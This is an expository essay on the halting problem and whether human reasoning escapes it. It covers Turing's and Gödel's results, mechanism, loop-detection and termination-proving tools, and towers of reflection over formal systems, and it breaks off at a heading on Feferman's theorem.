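# Can human reasoning escape the halting problem?

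## The halting problem and the claim that people stand outside it

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for any given program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. Work that Alan Turing published in 1936 led to a proof that no program can do this correctly in every case. Philosophers, logicians and programmers still disagree about whether the same limit applies to human reasoning. If it does not, no program, however large, could reproduce everything a human mind works out.

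The case for exempting people often starts from a very small program:

```
START:
GOTO START
```

The first line is a label and the second sends the computer back to it. A computer running this program never stops, and a person reading it sees at once that it never will. Some people conclude that the computer is stuck inside the program while the person looks at it from outside, and that this outside view is a power of the human mind that no algorithm has. A writer on Mind Matters (2021), a website of commentary on natural and artificial intelligence, is more cautious. He or she admits that there are many searches whose end nobody could predict, but still finds it intuitive that people are better than algorithms at telling whether arbitrary programs halt, because programmers routinely write complex software that works only if they have judged this correctly.

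The two-line example compares a computer that runs the program with a person who reads it. Computers can read programs too, and simple loop-detecting software flags this one immediately, so the example alone does not separate people from machines. Doing so would require harder programs, which come from Turing's result.

### A decider and the program that defeats it

A decider is a program that answers "halts" or "never halts" about other programs. Suppose somebody offers a perfect one, and call it H. It takes the text of a program P and an input x, always answers after a finite time, and is always right. Since a program is itself a piece of text, P can also serve as its own input, much as a compiler can compile its own source code. With H in hand, anyone can write a second program, D:

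```
D(P):
    if H(P, P) = "halts":
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

D takes the text of a program, uses H to find out whether that program halts on its own text, and then does the opposite. The next step is to run D on its own text.

If H(D, D) returns "halts", D loops forever, so H is wrong. If it returns "never halts", D halts, and H is wrong again. H must always return one of these answers, so a perfect H cannot exist. Wessen (2016), in *Not just a matter of time*, calls the two programs HALT and OPPOSITE and points out that HALT would no doubt be very complicated, but OPPOSITE is trivial to write once HALT exists. The contradiction must therefore come from assuming that HALT exists.

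Logicians call this a diagonal argument, a proof that defeats any proposed list or method by using it to build a case it gets wrong. The name comes from a table with a row for every program and a column for every program text that could be its input. D contradicts H's answers in the cells where a program receives its own text as input, and those cells form the diagonal.

For any decider H that someone could actually write, the proof also shows how to build a program D on which H fails, either by answering wrongly or by never answering. Suppose H runs the given program for a million steps and returns "never halts" if the program is still going. When D is run on its own text, it calls H, which simulates that same run of D up to the cutoff and returns "never halts". D then halts after more than a million steps, so H was wrong. A higher cutoff only makes D halt later. If H has no cutoff and simulates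 until the program finishes, it never returns an answer about D, and D runs forever waiting for one.

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes an imaginary device with a finite number of internal conditions, which reads and writes symbols on a paper tape one square at a time. This device, now called the Turing machine, has become the standard definition of an algorithm. Turing's machines were meant to print an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and did not have to halt. Turing called a machine "circle-free" if it goes on printing figures forever and "circular" if it prints only finitely many.

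The proof supposes a tester that can tell circular machines from circle-free ones. Turing uses it to build a machine that goes through all machine descriptions in order and, for the nth circle-free one, copies out the nth figure of the sequence that machine prints. Eventually it reaches its own description. The tester cannot class it as circular, since it gets through every stage in finite time. The tester cannot class it as circle-free either, because the machine would then need its next figure in order to find that same figure, and would never print again. *On Computable Numbers* mentions a more direct proof by reversal, closer to the one with D, which Turing set aside because it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

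The halting problem in today's form came later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) traces it to the logician Martin Davis in the early 1950s, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects and questions many statements that credit Turing with it.

### One program against all programs

The theorem rules out a single program that correctly decides halting for every program and input, but for any one program and input, some decider gives the right answer. If one decider always prints "halts" and another always prints "never halts", one of them is right about that case. "Undecidable" therefore describes the whole infinite family of questions, not any single question in it. Someone stuck on a hard case lacks only the knowledge of which answer is correct, and the theorem does not rule out finding that out.

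The claim that people can solve the halting problem splits along the same line. If it means that people can often tell whether a program halts, it is true, and true of software as well. If it means that people can tell for any program whatever, a few easy loops are very weak evidence. *Can humans solve the halting problem?* (2012), a blog post that preserves a passage deleted from Wikipedia, makes the point with a program of this kind:

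```
n = 1
repeat:
    if the divisors of n below n add up to n:
        stop
    n = n + 2
```

A number is called perfect if it equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 does (1 + 2 + 3 = 6). The program tries the odd numbers in turn and halts only if it finds a perfect one. When the post appeared, mathematicians had worked for centuries without settling whether an odd perfect number exists, so no one had been able to determine whether this program, about ten lines long in the post's version, would halt.

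A reader objected that this shows only that people had not answered the question, and leaves open whether they can. The post's author agreed, and said the example was meant for those who think people are clearly better than computers. That limited use of the example seems right, because an unsolved problem shows that people don't see the answer at a glance but doesn't prove that they can never find it.

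No machine computes the whole sequence whose n-th figure records whether the n-th machine is circle-free. Yet Turing allowed that, for all anyone then knew, any given number of its figures might be calculable, though not by a uniform process. After enough figures, going further would take "an essentially new method". A person who could always find the next method would escape this limit on machines without contradicting the theorem. Much of the later dispute is about whether people can do this, and whether a machine could too.

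### Why "never halts" is the hard half

Showing that a program halts is easier than showing that it never does. Anyone with enough patience can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but running it can't prove that it never will, because a program still running after a trillion steps may stop at the next one.

A computer can list every program that halts, but no computer can list every program that runs forever. To list the halting programs, it runs the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on, writing down each program when it stops. Every program that halts eventually appears on the list. If a computer could also list the programs that run forever, it could produce both lists side by side and wait for a given program to appear on one of them. It could then decide whether any program halts, which no computer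 can do.

So showing that a program never halts takes a proof, a finite argument about an infinite stretch of time. The proof for the two-line loop is short. After the jump, the computer is in exactly the condition it was in at the start, so it repeats the same steps forever. The search for an odd perfect number never returns to an earlier condition, because n keeps growing, and a proof that it runs forever would have to come from number theory.

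A computer with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many possible states, so it must either stop or repeat a state, and checking for repetition would be enough to tell whether it halts. The theorem concerns programs that may use as much memory as they need. Even for a real machine, the finite case is little help in practice, because a million on-off components allow 2 to the power 1,000,000 states, a number with about three hundred thousand digits.

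### Formal systems and their Gödel programs

When proof is needed to show that a program never halts, which programs anyone can judge depends on which proofs are available. Logicians make this precise with the formal system, a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can check. A program can also list the system's theorems by generating every string of symbols, shortest first, and recording what each valid proof proves. Two examples are Peano arithmetic, the usual axiom system for the whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for all ordinary mathematics.

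A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if it proves only true statements. A sound system must be consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system may still prove false statements.

Any sound formal system F yields a limited decider for the halting problem. The decider runs the given program while listing the theorems of F. It outputs "halts" if the program stops and "never halts" if F proves that the program never stops. Because F is sound, these outputs are always correct. By the diagonal argument, the decider must then give no answer for some program that runs forever, so some true statement of the form "this program never halts" has no proof in F.

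Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 how to construct such a statement explicitly, several years before Turing's paper. In terms of programs, the construction gives what one may call the Gödel program of F:

```
G:
    for each proof in F, shortest first:
        if it proves "G never halts":
            stop
```

G can refer to itself because a program can contain instructions for reconstructing its own text. Suppose F proved that G never halts. The search would reach that proof after finitely many steps, and G would stop. F would then have proved a false statement, which a sound system never does. So if F is sound, it contains no proof that G never halts, which means the search finds nothing and G runs forever.

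Anyone who accepts that F is sound can follow this short argument and conclude that G never halts, although F cannot prove it. This is the most serious form of the idea behind the two-line loop. Here too a person seems to see something from outside, but this time it is a real theorem that a powerful system of mathematics cannot prove.

The argument is mechanical, which is one limit on what follows from it. Given a specification of F, a program can write out G, so finding the case that F misses takes no special insight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* makes the corresponding point about Gödel's original sentence, which a purely mechanical procedure produces.

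The argument also shows only that G never halts if F is sound, or even just consistent. Had G halted, F could have proved as much by writing out its finite run, and would then have proved both that G halts and that it never does. F can itself prove "if F is consistent, then G never halts", as systems such as Peano arithmetic do. The person gets further than F only by having grounds to assert that F is consistent. Most mathematicians would say they have such grounds for Peano arithmetic. For an arbitrary system, perhaps with millions of axioms that nobody has read, it is much less clear what those grounds would be.

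Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of elementary arithmetic leaves some statements of its own language neither proved nor disproved. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, gives the usual gloss that there will always be true mathematical statements that do not follow from the axioms. The theorem concerns what one particular system can derive, and a statement that one system leaves open is provable in another (trivially so, if the other has it as an axiom). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls it a common misunderstanding to think the theorem shows that some truths cannot be proved in any system.

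Gödel's second theorem concerns the assumption that F is consistent. Let Con(F) be the arithmetical sentence expressing this assumption, which in effect means that no proof in F ends in 0 = 1. Con(F) is also a halting statement, since it is equivalent to the claim that a program searching F for a proof of 0 = 1 never stops. The theorem is that a consistent F with enough arithmetic cannot prove Con(F). F proves that if Con(F) holds, then G never halts. So if F also proved Con(F), it would prove that G never halts, which a consistent F cannot do.

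People can still often establish a system's consistency by a convincing argument that goes beyond that system. The theorem also gives an example of a consistent system that is not sound. If F is consistent, adding the false axiom that F is inconsistent produces no contradiction, because a contradiction would amount to a proof of Con(F) inside F.

Turing distinguished his 1936 result from Gödel's. Gödel had found statements that a given system neither proves nor refutes. *On Computable Numbers* shows that no general method can determine whether a given formula of the standard logical calculus is provable, which answered the *Entscheidungsproblem* ("decision problem") that David Hilbert had made famous.

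### The clerk with paper and pencil

Turing's paper connects these findings about machines to human calculation. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing introduced his new device by comparing it to "a man in the process of computing a real number".

Turing compares his machine in detail to a clerk writing symbols on squared paper. He argues that the number of different symbols must be finite, since with infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. The clerk can also take in only so many squares at a glance. Nobody can tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 without counting. The clerk's "states of mind" are finite in number too. For readers uneasy about that term, Turing adds that the clerk could stop after every step, leave a note saying how to go on, and come back having forgotten everything, so notes could replace states of mind. A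 machine can then copy the whole procedure, with one internal condition for each state of mind. Wittgenstein wrote of Turing's machines, "These machines are humans who calculate."

The impossibility result therefore applies to people first. A person who follows a fixed rule cannot solve the halting problem, even with unlimited time and paper. If people can solve it, they must do so by some means other than following a fixed rule.

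Much confusion in this dispute comes from running together three claims about rules, minds and brains.

The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. It is named for Turing and Alonzo Church, who independently reached equivalent definitions of computability. An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with paper and pencil to reach the result in finitely many steps, and that "demands no insight, intuition, or ingenuity" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "The Church–Turing Thesis"). Logicians accept the thesis almost universally, and Gödel accepted it once he had seen Turing's analysis. Turing thought it could not be proved mathematically, and described the status of a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition".

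Mechanism, the claim that everything a human mind can work out, even by insight and ingenuity, could be worked out by some Turing machine, is much stronger than the Church–Turing thesis. The thesis does not imply mechanism, because it covers only methods that by definition require no insight. So someone who believes that mathematical insight goes beyond all algorithms can consistently accept the thesis.

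The claim that the brain is a computer is close to the position, described in Rescorla's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, that the mind itself is a computational system. This claim is about how thinking happens, while mechanism is only about which results thinking can reach. If the brain works as a Turing machine does, mechanism follows, but the reverse does not hold. A brain might run on chemistry that nobody would call computation and still establish only results that a suitable Turing machine could also produce.

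Inferring the third claim from the first is a common mistake, which the philosopher Jack Copeland named the Church–Turing fallacy. *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* recounts how a philosopher opened a newly printed encyclopedia and found, in an entry under their own name, the statement that if Turing's thesis is correct, computers can reproduce mental processes. John Searle, who rejected the idea that computers think, argued in 1992 that Church's thesis makes it trivially true that a computer can simulate the brain's operations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the arguments Church and Turing gave do not support such a claim. Whether a Turing machine can simulate a brain is an empirical question that depends on the laws of physics.

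The same entry uses an imaginary device, the accelerating Turing machine, to show why physics matters. The machine takes one moment over its first step, half a moment over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on, completing infinitely many steps within two moments. To determine whether a program halts, it writes 0 on an answer square, simulates the program, and changes the 0 to 1 if the program halts. After two moments the square holds the right answer. Such a device is logically possible, but nobody knows how to build one. A process that could compute what no Turing machine can is called hypercomputation. If human reasoning involved such a process, mechanism would be false.

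Mechanism is trivially true of actual people, because a person answers only finitely many questions in a lifetime, and a Turing machine with a long enough table of stored answers could match all of them. Philosophers instead dispute whether it holds for an idealised mathematician with unlimited time, paper and attention, the same idealisation that Turing made for the clerk. According to Koellner (2018), the exact notion of a Turing machine and Gödel's discovery of incompleteness made the question precise.

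If mechanism is true of an idealised mathematician who never asserts a falsehood, then some Turing machine M lists exactly the statements that this mathematician can establish. We can write a program P that runs M and halts if M ever lists the statement that P never halts. By the reasoning already given for F, M never lists that statement, so P runs forever. So if mechanism holds, P never halts, but the mathematician can never establish this. The philosopher J. R. Lucas denied that human reasoners are limited in this way and concluded that mechanism is false.

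## Demonstrations: recognising a loop by reading the program

A person who reads the two-line GOTO loop sees that it never ends. One contributor to an online discussion tried to turn this into a demonstration that minds go beyond computation, by putting a comment inside the loop, roughly like this:

```
START:
    (comment: no computation can leave this loop, but you can)
GOTO START
```

The contributor asked readers to execute the program by reading it. A reader goes from the first line to the last, jumps back, perhaps reads the loop once more, then stops and does something else, whereas a computer executing the same program never stops. The contributor concluded that the reader leaves the loop "uncomputationally", and that a mind is therefore more than a computer.

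### Running a program and analysing it

A critic in the same discussion replied that the argument applies a strict sense of "execute" to the computer and a loose one to the person. In the strict sense, executing the program means obeying its instructions at every step, so a computer that left the loop would no longer be executing it. The loose sense also covers following the instructions for a while and then giving up. The reader never executed the program in the strict sense, because someone whose brain did nothing but obey those two lines would never do anything else again. In the loose sense, a computer can also execute the program and then leave it.

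The critic described software that recognises an infinite loop from its text. It simulates the loop one instruction at a time and compares each state of the simulated program with its recent states. If a state repeats, the software prints a message that the loop will never end, and stops.

The contributor answered that this software is a different program, working at another level, whereas the demonstration was about a computer running the loop itself. That is true, but it is equally true of the reader. Both the reader and the software examine the loop without running it. Computers often process programs this way. For example, a compiler translates a program's text, and other tools count its lines or search it for errors.

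Leaving a loop is also much easier than knowing that it never ends. Someone working by hand through a program that stops after ten billion steps would give up long before the end, just as they gave up on the GOTO loop, even though this program halts. A computer with a timer can give up too. The contributor suggested at one point that the exit might be random, and so not computational, but a person who leaves at random learns nothing about whether the program would have stopped. Only a justified verdict of "never halts" counts for the halting problem.

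The comment adds nothing to those grounds. If it said that only people who whistle can leave the loop, nobody would take a reader's leaving it as evidence about whistling. The critic granted that computers of the time could not understand an English comment and act on it, but saw no reason to think they never would. Language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, now read comments and code together. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) reports that they are often highly effective at predicting whether a program halts, but that when they predict it never will, they frequently fail to give a proof that a checker accepts.

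### Repeated configurations

The critic's software looks for the kind of repetition that proves the GOTO loop endless. The program has to repeat its whole configuration, meaning its position in the code and the contents of its memory. The proof also requires that the program take no input and make no random choices while it runs, since either could break the cycle.

Here is a program with a very small memory:

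```
x = 3
repeat:
    if x = 50: stop
    x = the last two digits of (x * x + 1)
```

The variable x can hold only the numbers from 0 to 99, so there are 100 possible configurations at the line that starts with "if". If the program reaches that line 101 times, x must have had the same value on two of those visits, so the program never halts. A detector could count the visits and output "never halts" at the 101st.

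But counting takes too long for larger memories. If a program has a single 64-bit variable, a detector checking a billion passes a second would need nearly 600 years to recognise a loop, even if the program had been repeating a cycle of six passes from the start.

Robert Floyd's cycle-finding method detects the loop sooner. The detector runs two copies of the program. In each round, the slow copy makes one pass through the loop and the fast copy makes two, and then the detector compares them. In the example, x takes the values 3, 10, 1, 2, 5, 26, 77, 30, and then 1 again, because 30 × 30 + 1 = 901, which ends in 01.

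| Round | x in the slow copy | x in the fast copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 77 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 26 | 5 |
| 6 | 77 | 77 |

After round 6, x is 77 in both copies. The slow copy has made six passes and the fast copy twelve, so x is the same after twelve passes as after six, and the program will repeat those six passes forever. Once both copies are in the cycle, the fast copy gains exactly one place per round, so it cannot skip past the slow one and catches up within one lap. When a program halts, the fast copy reaches the end first. For example, if x starts at 7, the next value is 50 and the fast copy stops in the first round.

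On the GOTO loop, the two copies are in the same state after one round. Floyd's method eventually gives the right answer for any program that uses a fixed amount of memory, and it doesn't require understanding what the program is for.

### Jolt, a tool for frozen software

*Detecting and Escaping Infinite Loops with Jolt* (Carbin, Misailovic and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool that gets running software out of endless loops. The paper opens with an email from Armando Solar-Lezama, a colleague at MIT whose copy of Word had frozen after an hour of unsaved work. He paused Word with a debugger, moved it to a point just past the endless loop and let it carry on, then finished the document and saved it. He had recognised the loop from outside the program and got Word out of it, and Jolt automates both steps.

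Jolt works only on programs built with its own compiler, which marks where each loop begins and ends. A user who suspects that a program has frozen can attach Jolt to it, and Jolt records the values that each pass through the loop writes to memory. If two passes in a row leave the same values, Jolt reports an infinite loop and lets the user jump to the code after the loop. Carbin and colleagues tried Jolt on eight infinite loops in five common utilities, including the text-search program grep. It detected seven, each in less than a second, and jumping out of a loop gave users more useful output than killing the program.

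The loop that Jolt missed was in indent, a program that tidies the layout of C code. Each pass added a character to a growing block of output, so memory was never the same twice. Jolt would also miss the six-value cycle in the example above, because it compares only consecutive passes. It can raise a false alarm when several parts of a program run at once. One part may loop without changing while it waits for another to alter some value, and a snapshot of the waiting part alone does not capture the whole configuration.

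Kling, Misailovic and colleagues (2012) followed Jolt with Bolt, which works on compiled programs that never went through a special compiler. The computer scientist Westley Weimer told MIT News that fundamental results in computer science meant Bolt could never get the choice of where to jump "exactly right", but that it would handle the vast majority of infinite loops.

### Loops that never repeat a configuration

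Many endless loops change something on every pass. The simplest just add to a number:

```
x = 1
while x is not 100:
    x = x + 2
```

If x can grow without limit, it has a new value on every pass, so no configuration recurs and Floyd's two copies run forever without meeting. But a reader can see that x goes 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 99, then 101, so it never equals 100.

To turn this into a proof, one needs an invariant, a statement that stays true however many times the loop repeats. It must be true when the program first reaches the loop, each pass must keep it true, and whenever it is true, the loop's condition for continuing must be true too. "x is greater than 0" meets the first two requirements but not the third, because 100 is also greater than 0. "x is odd" meets all three, because 1 is odd, adding 2 to an odd number gives an odd number, and no odd number equals 100. The loop therefore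 never ends.

Checking an invariant like this one is routine. A program can also search for one, the step that feels like insight, by trying candidates in order ("x is greater than 0", "x is odd", "x is a multiple of 3") and running the three checks on each. The search fails when the right invariant is not among the candidates or when the checks are too hard. The program that looks for an odd perfect number has an obvious invariant, that n is odd, but an odd number might still be perfect. Any invariant strong enough to show that this program never halts would also prove that no odd perfect number exists.

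An invariant that passes the three checks describes a set of states that the loop can never leave, called a closed recurrent set. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) reviews several ways of finding such sets automatically. A faulty loop usually ends for some inputs and runs forever for others, so no invariant covers every input. A method from 2014 therefore narrows down the inputs until it can prove that the loop never ends for those that remain.

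Another approach also looks for repetition, but in a partial description of the memory. *Non-Termination Proving* (Vanegue, Villard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loop that runs as long as x is not zero and only adds 1 to y. The full configuration never recurs because y keeps growing, but the description "x = 1" does recur, and it alone determines whether the loop continues. The paper's tool, Pulse∞, discards variables that don't affect the conditions in the code, then looks for a repeat. Carbin and colleagues had suggested extending Jolt in a similar way, which might have let it detect the loop in indent.

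Vanegue and colleagues ran Pulse∞ on over 100 million lines of code and found more than 30 previously unreported endless loops and recursions. One was in a Linux network driver, which under some conditions waits a tenth of a second and tries again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Programmers had written this code, and many had presumably read it, without noticing the problem. The tool also raised 203 false alarms, so people still have to check its reports.

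### Proving that a loop stops

Programmers usually want to know that a loop halts from every starting value, and running it can't prove this when there are infinitely many. The standard proof uses a ranking function, a whole-number quantity computed from the program's variables that gets smaller on every pass and never drops below zero while the loop is running. Such a quantity can't shrink forever, so the loop must stop.

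Sometimes the choice is easy. In a loop that subtracts 1 from x and continues while x is positive, x itself will do. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, discuss a harder one, in which x and y can start as any whole numbers:

```
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
```

If x starts at 5 and y at −3, then x goes 5, 8, 10, 11, 11, 10, 8, 5, 1, −4, and the loop stops. So x is not a ranking function, because it rises at first. Li and colleagues show that no formula of the form ax + by + c, with fixed numbers a, b and c, is one either.

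A pair of numbers does work. The first number is 1 − y when y is zero or negative, and 0 when y is positive. The second is x. Pairs are ordered as a dictionary orders words, by the first number and then, if those are equal, by the second. From the same starting values the pairs are (4, 5), (3, 8), (2, 10), (1, 11), (0, 11), (0, 10), (0, 8), (0, 5) and (0, 1), and each pair after the first comes earlier in this order than the one before it.

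The same happens from any starting point. As long as y is zero or negative, each pass adds 1 to y, which lowers the first number by 1. Once y is positive, the first number stays at 0 and each pass subtracts at least 1 from x. The first number can fall only finitely many times, and x can then fall only finitely many times before it reaches zero or less. The loop therefore always stops, provided that the numbers don't overflow the computer's storage, a possibility Li and colleagues set aside.

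Every terminating program that makes no random choices has a ranking function, because the number of loop passes remaining can serve as one. Finding a usable formula for such a function is, in general, as hard as the halting problem. Tools therefore search among particular kinds of formula, and more recently they have begun to use language models to suggest candidates.

RAINFALL, Li and colleagues' system, does the latter. It puts four blanks into the code around a loop and has a language model fill them with a proposed ranking function and the claims that would make it valid. Conventional software then checks that the model has not altered the program to make the proof easier, that no required claim is missing, and that all the claims are true. If a check fails, RAINFALL sends the model an explanation, such as values for which a claim is false, and prompts it again. If it runs out of time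 or queries, it returns "Unknown".

RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 C programs, 22 more than PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category of the 2026 SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verification tools. All the test programs terminate, so the result measures how often RAINFALL can find a proof that exists, not how well it tells endless loops from finite ones. The result is still relevant to the idea that spotting why a loop must end takes a human mind, because one program made the suggestions and another checked them.

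### A program that escapes the detector

Someone can now put all these methods together in one detector, W, which runs Floyd's method, tries out invariants and tries out ranking functions. Suppose that W is never wrong when it gives a verdict, although it may answer "unknown" or go on searching without end. One step of the diagonal argument produces a program that W cannot judge:

```
E:
    run W on the text of E
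    if W answers "never halts": stop
    otherwise: loop forever
```

E does the opposite of whatever W predicts, as D did with H, so W cannot answer "halts" or "never halts" without being wrong. It must either answer "unknown", which sends E into its endless loop, or search forever, which leaves E waiting for the result. In both cases E never halts and W never reports it.

If W uses only Floyd's method, it starts two copies of E. Each copy begins by running W on E, which starts two more copies, and so on. The simulations nest deeper and deeper and use more and more memory, so no configuration ever recurs for the method to detect. This is consistent with the success of Floyd's method on programs with a fixed amount of memory, because E is not such a program. Simulating a program takes more memory than running it, so if E's memory were fixed, E would need more than that amount to simulate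 itself.

W, the detector meant to stand in for a person looking at the loop from outside, is itself a program, so it fails on some other program. Better methods for finding invariants, or a more capable language model inside W, would only change which program that is.

### What would make a human watcher different

A person who follows this argument knows that E runs forever, which W cannot report. But this conclusion depends on W never being wrong, just as the conclusion about the Gödel program depended on F being consistent. A proof of a few lines shows that Floyd's method is never wrong. Pulse∞ gave 203 false alarms, so the assumption fails for it, and the argument alone doesn't show whether the corresponding E halts. Pulse∞ might wrongly answer "never halts", and then E would stop.

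A person can also tell that E never halts when W cannot, but so can some programs. Adding to W a rule that E never halts gives a better detector, though it will miss some other program that never halts. There is a whole family of theorems about what happens when this is repeated through many levels.

A human watcher would differ from a detector in the relevant sense if no program gave the same verdicts as the person. Building E requires the text of the detector, and nobody has the text of a program that gives a particular person's verdicts about loops. If such a program exists, there is an endless program that the person too will fail to recognise as endless, as the idealised mathematician failed with P. If none exists, mechanism is false. People would recognise that GOTO START never ends in either case, so this is not evidence for either.

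Harder loops are better evidence, but only that human reasoning goes beyond particular detectors. A person who explains why x never equals 100 is not merely checking for repeated configurations, because that method fails on this loop. If someone settled a program that defeated every existing termination tool, this would show that people sometimes have methods those tools lack. Such demonstrations can rule out particular detectors as models of human reasoning, but not all detectors, because a machine with a table of stored answers could match any finite collection of verdicts. Anyone claiming that people escape the limit would need to show that, for every correct detector, people could recognise an endless program that it misses.

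## Theorems about adding higher levels of reasoning

Adding the rule "E never halts" to the detector W suggests that each level of reasoning can settle whatever the level below it leaves open. Logicians have studied this approach since the 1930s, using formal systems instead of detectors, and they know fairly precisely how much it can settle.

### Building the tower

Let F0 be Peano arithmetic and G0 its Gödel program. F0 proves that G0 never halts if F0 is consistent, but not that F0 is consistent. So add the missing statement as an axiom:

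F1 = F0 + Con(F0)

F1 proves in one step that G0 never halts, using the new axiom and the conditional that F0 already had. Logicians call this kind of step reflection, because the person taking it reflects on a system they already accept.

F1 is a formal system, so it has a Gödel program, G1, which it cannot settle. The system F2 = F1 + Con(F1) settles G1 but not its own Gödel program, G2, and the same happens at every later step.

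The tower continues even after infinitely many steps. A short program can print the axioms of F0 and then Con(F0), Con(F1), Con(F2) and so on without end, because it can write out each of these sentences from the one before. Together these axioms form a formal system called Fω (ω is the Greek letter omega), which settles every program in the sequence G0, G1, G2 and so on. But a proof in Fω uses only finitely many axioms, so each theorem of Fω is already a theorem of one of the systems F0, F1, F2 and so on. Fω can't settle its own Gödel program, and neither can any system below it.

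| System | Axioms | Newly settles | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0 | Peano arithmetic | | G0 |
| F1 | F0 + Con(F0) | G0 | G1 |
| F2 | F1 + Con(F1) | G1 | G2 |
| Fω | F0 + Con(F0) + Con(F1) + ... | nothing that every finite level missed | Gω |
| Fω+1 | Fω + Con(Fω) | Gω | Gω+1 |

If F0 is sound, each new axiom is true, so every system in the table is sound. A bottom level that is only consistent can lead to a contradiction. The earlier example of a consistent but unsound system was F0 with the false axiom that F0 is inconsistent. Because this system contains F0, it proves its own inconsistency, so adding the statement that it is consistent produces a contradiction. Anyone who adds levels this way has to be right that the bottom level is sound, or at least right about more than its consistency.

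### Ordinals and their notations

Labels such as ω and ω+1 are ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers. An ordinal is the length of a line of items in which anyone who keeps jumping back to earlier items, however far each jump goes, must reach the first item after finitely many jumps. The whole numbers from 0 up, in their usual order, form a line of length ω. The negative numbers in their usual order have no ordinal length, because from −1 one can go back to −2, −3 and so on without end.

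Moving 0 to the back of the line gives 1, 2, 3, ..., 0, which has length ω+1. A person starting from 0 can jump back to a million or any other number, but can then make only finitely many more jumps. Putting all the even numbers before all the odd ones gives ω+ω. Pairs of whole numbers in dictionary order, used above to prove that a loop ends, form a line of length ω times ω, or ω². The lengths continue through ω³ and ω^ω to much longer ones. The statistician I. J. Good described the sequence as a theology, with a Zeus for each whole number, another Zeus who made all of those, another who made that one, and so on.

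A computer cannot store an infinite line, but it can run a program that determines which of any two items comes first. For the line of length ω+1, the program puts 0 after every other number and otherwise puts the smaller number first. Such a program is a notation for the ordinal. The notation is correct if its line contains no endless sequence of earlier and earlier items.

One can build a tower along any notation. Each item in the line gets its own system, consisting of F0 and a consistency axiom for the system of every earlier item. The system for the whole line consists of F0 and a consistency axiom for every item's system. A line of length ω with the ordinary notation yields Fω, and a line of length ω+1 yields Fω+1. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998) defines an ordinal logic more generally as any uniform, effective way of assigning a formal system to each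 notation.

An incorrect notation may yield an inconsistent system, which would prove every statement, including that the two-line GOTO loop halts.

### Turing's theorem, and the trick in its proof

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing asked whether towers of this kind can prove every truth of a certain sort. They can for the statements that matter most to the halting problem. If a program never halts, then some notation for ω+1 yields a system that proves it never halts. The proof of this theorem shows why it doesn't provide the escape that the GOTO demonstration promised, even though the theorem covers every endless program and ω+1 is only just past the first infinite level.

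The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* points out that the essential trick already works at the bottom of the tower. Let Q be any program that in fact never halts, and list the axioms of Peano arithmetic in a peculiar way:

```
for n = 1, 2, 3, ...:
    print the nth axiom of F0
    if Q stops within n steps: print "0 = 1"
```

Since Q never halts, this program prints exactly the axioms of F0. If Q halted, the program would also print "0 = 1", and the printed axioms would be inconsistent. F0 can prove this implication, so F0 together with the statement that the printed axioms are consistent proves that Q never halts.

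A person has grounds for accepting the new axiom only if he or she knows that the program will never print "0 = 1", and that means knowing that Q never halts. So although the step looks like ordinary reflection on Peano arithmetic, the theorem only restates an answer that was built into the choice of listing.

In Turing's tower the listing at the bottom is fixed, so the trick has to wait until level ω, where the notation determines how to gather up the finite levels. The encyclopedia's version of the proof defines a system T whose axioms come from an endless series of levels:

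```
level n of T:
    if Q has not stopped within n steps: use Fn
    otherwise: use T + Con(T)
```

T can refer to itself in this way, just as a Gödel program can. If Q never halts, every level is the ordinary one and T is Fω with an unusual notation. If Q did halt, T would include T + Con(T) and so prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem only an inconsistent system does. F0 can also prove that if T is consistent, Q never halts. So T + Con(T), which is at level ω+1 if Q never halts, proves that Q never halts. The proof doesn't use the infinitely many axioms Con(F0), Con(F1) and so on.

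Suppose there is no odd perfect number, so a program searching for one never stops. Then a system at level ω+1 proves that the search never stops, but one must already know this to know that the system's notation is correct. Turing made the same point using Fermat's last theorem, which was unproved at the time. He called the completeness result "of no value" because accepting the notation would amount to assuming the theorem. Welch's *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary* describes Turing's results as equivocal and perhaps somewhat disappointing to him.

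If the theorems provable at each level depended only on the level's ordinal and not on the notation for it, the lowest level that proves a theorem would measure the theorem's depth. Turing proved that this cannot work, roughly as follows. With the ordinary notation, level ω+1 proves that Gω never halts, and no finite level does. For any program Q, we can write a notation for a line that gains one item at each step for as long as Q runs, with one extra item placed after all the others. The line has length ω+1 if Q never halts and a finite length if Q halts. If only the length mattered, the system built along this line would prove that Gω never halts if and only if Q never halts. A computer could then list every program that never halts by searching all these systems for that one theorem, which is impossible. So different notations for the same ordinal must sometimes yield different theorems.

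### Feferman's completeness theorem

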